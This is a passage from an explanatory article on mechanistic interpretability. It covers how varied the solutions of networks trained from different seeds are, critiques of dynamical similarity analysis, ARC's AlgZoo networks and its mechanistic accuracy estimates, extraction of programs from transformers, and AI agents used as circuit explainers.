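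The assumption about linear maps is also hard to meet. In a modular addition network, a layer that contains only the separate positions of *a* and *b* does not meet it, because no linear map can turn those positions into a wave in *a*+*b*. The theorems would still hold for such a layer, but *e* would be so large that the bounds would be of little use.

### Variety among recurrent networks

Neuroscientists who train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits have also often analysed one network and assumed that others would be similar. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed that networks with identical hyperparameters can learn qualitatively different solutions. The researchers reduced each network's dynamics to a simpler description, then used these descriptions to sort the solutions into a handful of classes.

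Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes solutions more or less varied. They call this variety solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds in each main comparison:

- remembering the last signal on each of several channels
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
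- producing a sine wave of a requested frequency
- tracking a position from speed and direction.

Huang and colleagues stopped training each network soon after its error fell below a threshold set for the task, so the networks they compared had similar losses. They then measured how much the networks varied at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or, in the pulse task, the delay) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they measured the distance between every pair of networks with dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes over time, and averaged the results.

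For weights, they used the distance

min‖*W*₁ − *P*ᵀ*W*₂*P*‖,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the recurrent weights of two networks and *P* renumbers the units of the second. Taking the minimum over all renumberings ensures that two networks do not count as different merely because their units are in a different order.

| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
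| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | Less | Less | Less |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, the extent to which the network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Weaker feature learning can itself increase variety, so the researchers held feature learning constant when they tested the effect of size. They also used penalties that pushed many weights towards zero or reduced the number of independent patterns in the weight matrix.

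On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics were more alike, but their weights differed more. One likely reason is that harder tasks require stronger feature learning, which moves the weights further from their starting values and leaves them more scattered. Networks with similar dynamics can still behave differently. Stronger feature learning made networks more alike on the training task but more varied on longer trials, and Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused this variation.

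The results for dynamics and behaviour support the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The sorting networks suggest that making a task harder can also change which algorithm is most common, without steadily reducing the variety. As their vocabulary grew, the usual solution changed from single-stage to two-stage, so the mixture was most even at some intermediate vocabulary size.

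An average distance also cannot show whether networks fall into groups. Suppose 50 networks form two tight clusters of 25, one unit apart. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 625 include a network from each cluster, so the average distance is about 0.51. Fifty networks that were all 0.51 units from one another would have the same average but no clusters. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work.

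Comparing networks trained from different seeds can also miss solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear map can relate its activity to that of earlier networks. Recurrent networks often store information in stable states that their activity settles into. The new networks instead stored it in activity that kept changing, and they sometimes did better under difficult conditions outside the training data. Similarity between networks trained from different seeds therefore shows what training tends to produce, which may be a small part of what the architecture can do.

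### Comparing dynamics

Most methods for comparing networks look at the shapes that their activations form, as the Betti numbers did for modular addition. A recurrent network's computation is a rule for getting from one state to the next, and two networks can trace similar shapes while following different rules. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, to compare the rules directly. It has four steps:

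1. Run both networks and record their hidden states over time.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones, which gives a longer list of numbers. With enough earlier states, a linear rule can approximate complicated dynamics.
3. For each network, fit a matrix *A* that predicts the next list from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one network's axes to make the two matrices as similar as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

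The distance is

min‖*A*₁ − *CA*₂*C*⁻¹‖,

where *C* is a rotation or reflection. *CA*₂*C*⁻¹ describes the second network's rule in the new axes, so networks do not count as different just because their activity points in different directions.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks with four architectures, each trained to remember the last signal on each of three channels. A signal can be 1 or −1, so there are eight possible memories, and every network stored them as eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. A comparison of shapes separated the networks by architecture. The DSA distances were close to zero and did not separate them, which is the correct result if the networks share dynamics.

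Ostrow and colleagues also tried the reverse case with three artificial systems, which had a single stable state, two stable states and a line of stable states. They chose the inputs so that all three followed almost the same average path. DSA separated the systems, but comparing shapes did not.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems compute in the same way. Their standard is conjugacy, which requires a one-to-one relabelling *h* of states such that

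*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)),

where *f* and *g* are the rules of the two systems. Taking a step and then relabelling the state must give the same result as relabelling the state and then taking a step.

A valid relabelling may stretch some regions of the state space and squeeze others, which a rotation cannot do. DSA can therefore give a large distance between equivalent systems. It can also give a small distance between different systems, if a rotation matches their matrices but does not correspond to any relabelling of states. Better data would not remove this second problem, because it can occur even when the linear descriptions are exact. Ostrow and colleagues had suggested letting *C* be any invertible matrix when the only question is whether systems are conjugate. That would help with stretched systems but also allow more false matches.

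Godara and colleagues propose a method that considers only matrices derived from possible relabellings. They tested it on the rule *x* → *kx*(1 − *x*), using ten values of *k* between 2 and 4. They made an equivalent copy of each system by relabelling its states with *x* + θ sin(π*x*). A good method should give the same distances whether it compares the originals with one another or with the copies. The new method largely did so, unlike DSA. However, they gave their method a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and for a real network nobody knows which family to search.

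This criticism applies to the table's dynamics column, because Huang and colleagues measured dynamics with DSA. Their results show that networks became more alike by that measure, but not necessarily that they used more similar algorithms. A later paper by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues adds that DSA does not consider how inputs affect a network's activity. This could matter most for tasks with more input channels, where the shared inputs might make the networks look more alike. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a method that separates a network's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs and compares each part.

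### Collections of networks and agreement between seeds

Researchers need large sets of trained networks to test such methods. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025) provides 12 collections containing about 2,500 networks and more than 60,000 checkpoints. Ten contain image classifiers, one contains GPT-2 language models and one contains networks that solve a physics equation. The networks have between 11,000 and 900 million parameters.

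Schürholt and colleagues varied the noisiness of training and the amount of data relative to network size, so that their collections of networks covered five known training regimes. They call these regimes phases, using the word in a different sense. The regimes depend on the training loss, how sharply the loss rises around a solution, whether a path of low loss connects two solutions, and how similar the outputs of networks from different seeds are. These regimes distinguish networks that underfit, overfit or generalise, and are not based on which algorithms the networks learn.

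Clock and Pizza networks with perfect accuracy could easily fall into the same regime. The collections provide useful variety, but they do not come with known algorithms for checking a method's groupings. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks have known algorithms, although they cover only one task and come from programs that people wrote.

When a method finds the same components in networks from many seeds, the agreement may show only that the method is consistent, not that the components are correct. For example, a search for circles in the embeddings would consistently miss the difference between Clock and Pizza networks. Researchers also need to check that the components explain what each network does.

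*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components that add up to the original weights. For any input, as few components as possible should matter, and the model's output should stay almost the same when any combination of the others is removed. These criteria do not depend on agreement between seeds.

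Suppose a network has ten components and three matter for a given input. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep or remove the other seven, and many more if components can be partly removed. Random trials could miss a combination that changes the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues' method searches for the most damaging combinations during training. A component that fails this test is a poor description of the network even if it appears in every seed. A similar search could strengthen the congruity test, which relies on the assumption that unimportant components remain unimportant when several of them change together.

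## Explaining every network in a collection

After grouping similar networks, researchers still have to explain at least one from each group, which has usually required a new study by specialists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants a procedure that can explain any network's behaviour from its weights. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of small recurrent networks and transformers that serve as test cases. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

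### Explanations as estimates

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task, meaning an estimate deduced from the network's weights instead of measured on sample inputs. If a network has to choose among ten positions, the 10 per cent accuracy expected from random guessing counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC's long-term aim is to estimate how often a powerful AI system would behave dangerously, including in situations too rare to turn up in a sample.

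A researcher at ARC says the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but he gives one rule, which is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In one of his examples, each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 of the numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling would put the average score of all the numbers at 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate would use an average of zero for the unchecked numbers, because there is no reason to expect either sign. The overall average would then be 40 ÷ 2³⁰, which is almost zero.

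Unlike the compact proofs for group multiplication, a mechanistic estimate carries no guarantee, so ARC needs a way to judge its quality. The more practical yardstick compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, testing it on *n* random inputs gives an average squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*.

If a network's accuracy is 95.3 per cent, estimating it from 1,000 sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Making that error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many inputs. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling.

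ARC also uses a stricter yardstick, surprise accounting, to decide whether it fully understands a network. It adds up

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains once we have the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing as predicted. If an explanation depends on a check that had a 1 in 2,048 chance of succeeding, the check adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly speaking, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would work as well, training supplied 40 bits of optimisation.

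### The 10-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, *x*₀ and then *x*₁, and has to pick the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons. ARC first rescales them, which makes the weights easier to read without changing the network's answers. After the first number, the neurons have the values

*A* = ReLU(*x*₀) and *B* = ReLU(−*x*₀),

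and after the second number they have the values

*A′* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *pA* + *qB*) and *B′* = ReLU(−*x*₁ + *rA* − *sB*).

The weights *p* and *s* are between 0 and 1, while *q* and *r* are at least 1. The gap between the logits of the two positions is

Δ = *vB′* − *uA′*,

where *u* and *v* are positive. The network picks *x*₁ if Δ is positive and *x*₀ if it is negative.

In the simplest case, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* all equal 1. Then *A′* is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀), which switches on only when *x*₁ is larger, and *B′* is ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), which switches on only when *x*₀ is larger. For the inputs 3 and 5, *A′* is 2, *B′* is 0 and Δ is negative, so the network correctly picks the 3. ARC built this version by hand, and it never makes a mistake.

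In the trained network, the weights are not exactly 1, so both neurons can be on together. Δ is piecewise linear, meaning it follows a different straight-line formula in each of six regions. The region depends on the sign of *x*₀ and on which neurons are on after the second number.

| Neurons on | Δ if *x*₀ is positive | Δ if *x*₀ is negative | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A′* only | *u*(*px*₀ − *x*₁) | *u*(*qx*₀ − *x*₁) | *x*₀, always correct |
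| *B′* only | *v*(*rx*₀ − *x*₁) | *v*(*sx*₀ − *x*₁) | *x*₁, always correct |
| Both | (*up* + *vr*)*x*₀ − (*u* + *v*)*x*₁ | (*uq* + *vs*)*x*₀ − (*u* + *v*)*x*₁ | Wrong only if *x*₀ and *x*₁ are nearly equal |

The ranges of the weights ensure that *A′* can be on alone only when *x*₁ is the larger number, and *B′* only when *x*₀ is. Mistakes can therefore occur only in the two regions where both neurons are on, which are wedges around the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. If the coefficients of *x*₀ and *x*₁ were equal in these wedges, Δ would change sign exactly on that line and the network would make no mistakes.

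In the trained network the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian, which leaves a thin sliver of wrong answers in each wedge. Together the slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full turn. The test inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction in the plane, so the error rate should be

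1 ÷ (2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

ARC then counts the surprise:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on
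- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients are nearly equal in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4 bits look redundant, since the first step had already compared the ratios of the coefficients in those four regions, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, with 1.) ARC argues that 40 plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a reasonable argument rather than a measurement, and such a match would be harder to judge by eye in a larger network.

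### Where the analysis stopped

Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, a full check would involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons and takes three numbers as input, ARC reduced the work by treating parts of the network as approximately symmetrical. It produced two estimates of the network's 98.5 per cent accuracy, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis also helped ARC build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

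The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Here ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable. At each new input *x*, three of them approximately follow these rules, where *n*₂ and *n*₄ are the previous values of neurons 2 and 4:

- neuron 2 becomes ReLU(*n*₂ + *n*₄)
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − *n*₂ − *n*₄)
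- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(*n*₂ + *n*₄ − *x*).

Starting from zero, the inputs 3, 1, 5 and 2 give the following values.

| Input just read | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest of all the inputs except the latest one. Neuron 4 holds how much the latest input raised the maximum, and neuron 7 holds how far that input falls below the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar quantities, with the second and third most recent inputs left out of the maximum.

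Taking the maximum of all the inputs except one helps to find the second-largest number. With 3, 1, 5 and 2, leaving out the 5 gives 3, the second-largest, while leaving out any other number gives 5. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. That design needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot simply be a copy of it.

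The analysis stopped after five of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The rules above are also approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complicated neurons. Most interpretability researchers would count five clearly described neurons as progress, but the explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard because it does not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

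### Why one network is not enough

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A method that always answered "95.3 per cent" would win on this network without any analysis, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks. Generating these takes little computation if noise is repeatedly added to the network's weights, enough to change its accuracy significantly. Training networks from different seeds is better but takes more computation, and ARC has published five such networks with the same architecture.

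Noisy copies all come from one original network, so a method could pass by using facts about that network, such as the roles of neurons 2 and 4. A network from another seed may keep the running maximum in different neurons, or may not compute it at all. To succeed across seeds, a method has to find the relevant structure by itself, so the challenge tests whether an explanation procedure transfers. Nobody has shown whether the five networks share an algorithm.

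This standard also allows for many explanations fitting one network, since any explanation that gives a good estimate is acceptable. But a good estimate need not reveal which algorithm the network uses. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm rather than a person will read it. A researcher mapping the different solutions to a task would still have to work out which explanations describe the same solution.

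### Progress since January 2026

The challenge still appears to be open. Martin Keane, who took it up on the forum LessWrong, found that removing almost any neuron from the 432-parameter network sharply reduces its accuracy. He divided most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and confirmed that neuron 7 compares the input with the running maximum. He also recorded which neurons are on at each step. Once these are known, every step is linear, so the whole sequence reduces to a product of matrices. But he learned which neurons are on largely by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce this from the weights.

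ARC itself has concentrated on untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average value after the ReLU is σ ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4σ. The method also tracks the main ways in which the activations depart from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

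Training creates more specific dependencies between neurons, which this method does not account for. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leaves the details to future work. When ARC launched a public contest in mid-2026 to improve its methods for random networks, it wrote that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

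Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The networks in the contest's first main round had 32 layers, and most of the best methods were variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the next round, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers halved the depth and made the layers four times as wide to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

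*Returning to ARC*, an essay by ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network, so that a training procedure could do both. The director puts the chance of the second at below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. The work on AlgZoo gives little reason to raise these estimates, since the difficulties began at a few hundred parameters.

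### Turning transformers into programs

Researchers who want explanations that people can read have tried to extract programs from trained networks. In an early attempt in 2024, Michaud and colleagues converted small recurrent networks into tables of states and the moves between them, and then into Python code. They succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. Huang and colleagues developed a method for transformers, and their program for a sorting network resembled the single-stage solution.

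They translate each network into a version of RASP with four main operations. "Select" and "aggregate" together represent an attention head, an element-wise operation represents an MLP, and "project" converts the result into logits.

1. Rewrite the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if linear operations can stand in for the network's rescaling steps.
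2. Delete the parts that make little difference to the output. An optimiser searches for the parts to delete, trading the length of the program against its agreement with the network.
3. Replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "attend to the previous position", wherever the predictions survive the change.
4. Keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. To match on an input, the program has to make the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

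The deletions are necessary because the first translation can be very long. When the task was to find the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program, and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three-line program, which counts the characters and uses the counts as logits.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as copying or sorting. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, and the network had to predict which symbols could come next.

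| Tasks | Number of tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network handles longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, network handles longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

Many of the programs are easy to follow. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the method recovered the induction circuit with no guidance. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, a closing bracket if the difference is positive, and the end of the string if the difference is zero.

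The method can also find different algorithms for one task. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, it extracted one program that combines information about three tokens at a time in an element-wise operation and another that uses only attention. Different seeds could also lead to different programs, though in practice these were often similar. The method is close to what researchers need to map solutions, because nobody has to list the possible algorithms in advance. However, two programs can look different and still carry out the same steps, so someone has to compare them.

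The success rates in the table do not show how often a randomly chosen seed would yield a program, because for each task Huang and colleagues kept the network that did best on longer inputs, sometimes with a few others. The 90 per cent threshold is also based on random inputs, so a program could pass while behaving differently from the network on rare inputs, such as the lists of consecutive integers on which the single-stage sorting networks failed.

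### Networks that fail on longer inputs

Huang and colleagues argue that the failed extractions are informative, because a network that cannot handle longer inputs probably does not contain a short, general program. They compared programs with networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a network that fails on the longer ones would have to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When they compared the two only on the lengths used in training, they could extract programs from some of these networks. Such a program may not match the network on longer inputs, so it may not explain why the network fails there.

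For other networks, the method failed to extract a program even at the training lengths, where these networks do the task well. They may use many special rules that have no short description. But the method can also fail for technical reasons. It extracted programs from the networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not from the one for a depth of 3, where a linear operation could not replace the rescaling steps. This failure is not a good reason to think that the network for a depth of 3 uses a fundamentally different algorithm. A failed extraction is weak evidence about what a network does, which limits the method's use for comparing good and bad solutions, as in the sorting experiments.

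### AI agents as interpreters

AI agents can write and run experiments, so they might be able to do a human interpreter's work on many networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested this on small transformers. One two-layer transformer computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the string x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The agents received a circuit that researchers had already located, and their task was to explain what its parts do.

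The language model agents often produced useful explanations, but no model was consistently the best. Generating hypotheses did not seem to be the main obstacle, and the results also depended on how well the agents designed their tests and ran their code. The benchmark does not rely on famous circuits, because an agent may remember the published explanation instead of working it out.

That risk matters for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which compares an agent's conclusions with those of human experts on six published circuits. Even if the agent remembered nothing about those circuits, agreement with an expert would be an imperfect check when several explanations can fit the same network. The check is also unavailable for networks that no expert has studied, where agents would be most useful.

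AI systems can also check each other. In *Mechanist* (2026), one agent proposes a mechanism, another designs and runs the experiments, and a third assesses whether the results support the conclusion. A separate model, GPT-5.4, reviews the work, and the agents revise it until the conclusions seem reliable or the revision budget runs out. These checks can catch faulty experiments, but the reviewers may miss the same things as the agent that proposed the mechanism. For example, if they could all recognize only the Clock algorithm, they might mistake a Pizza network for a Clock network.

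Agents could instead submit their explanations in a form a computer can test, such as a program to run alongside the network or an estimate of the network's accuracy under changes to its weights. These tests don't require a published answer, so they would also work on unfamiliar networks.
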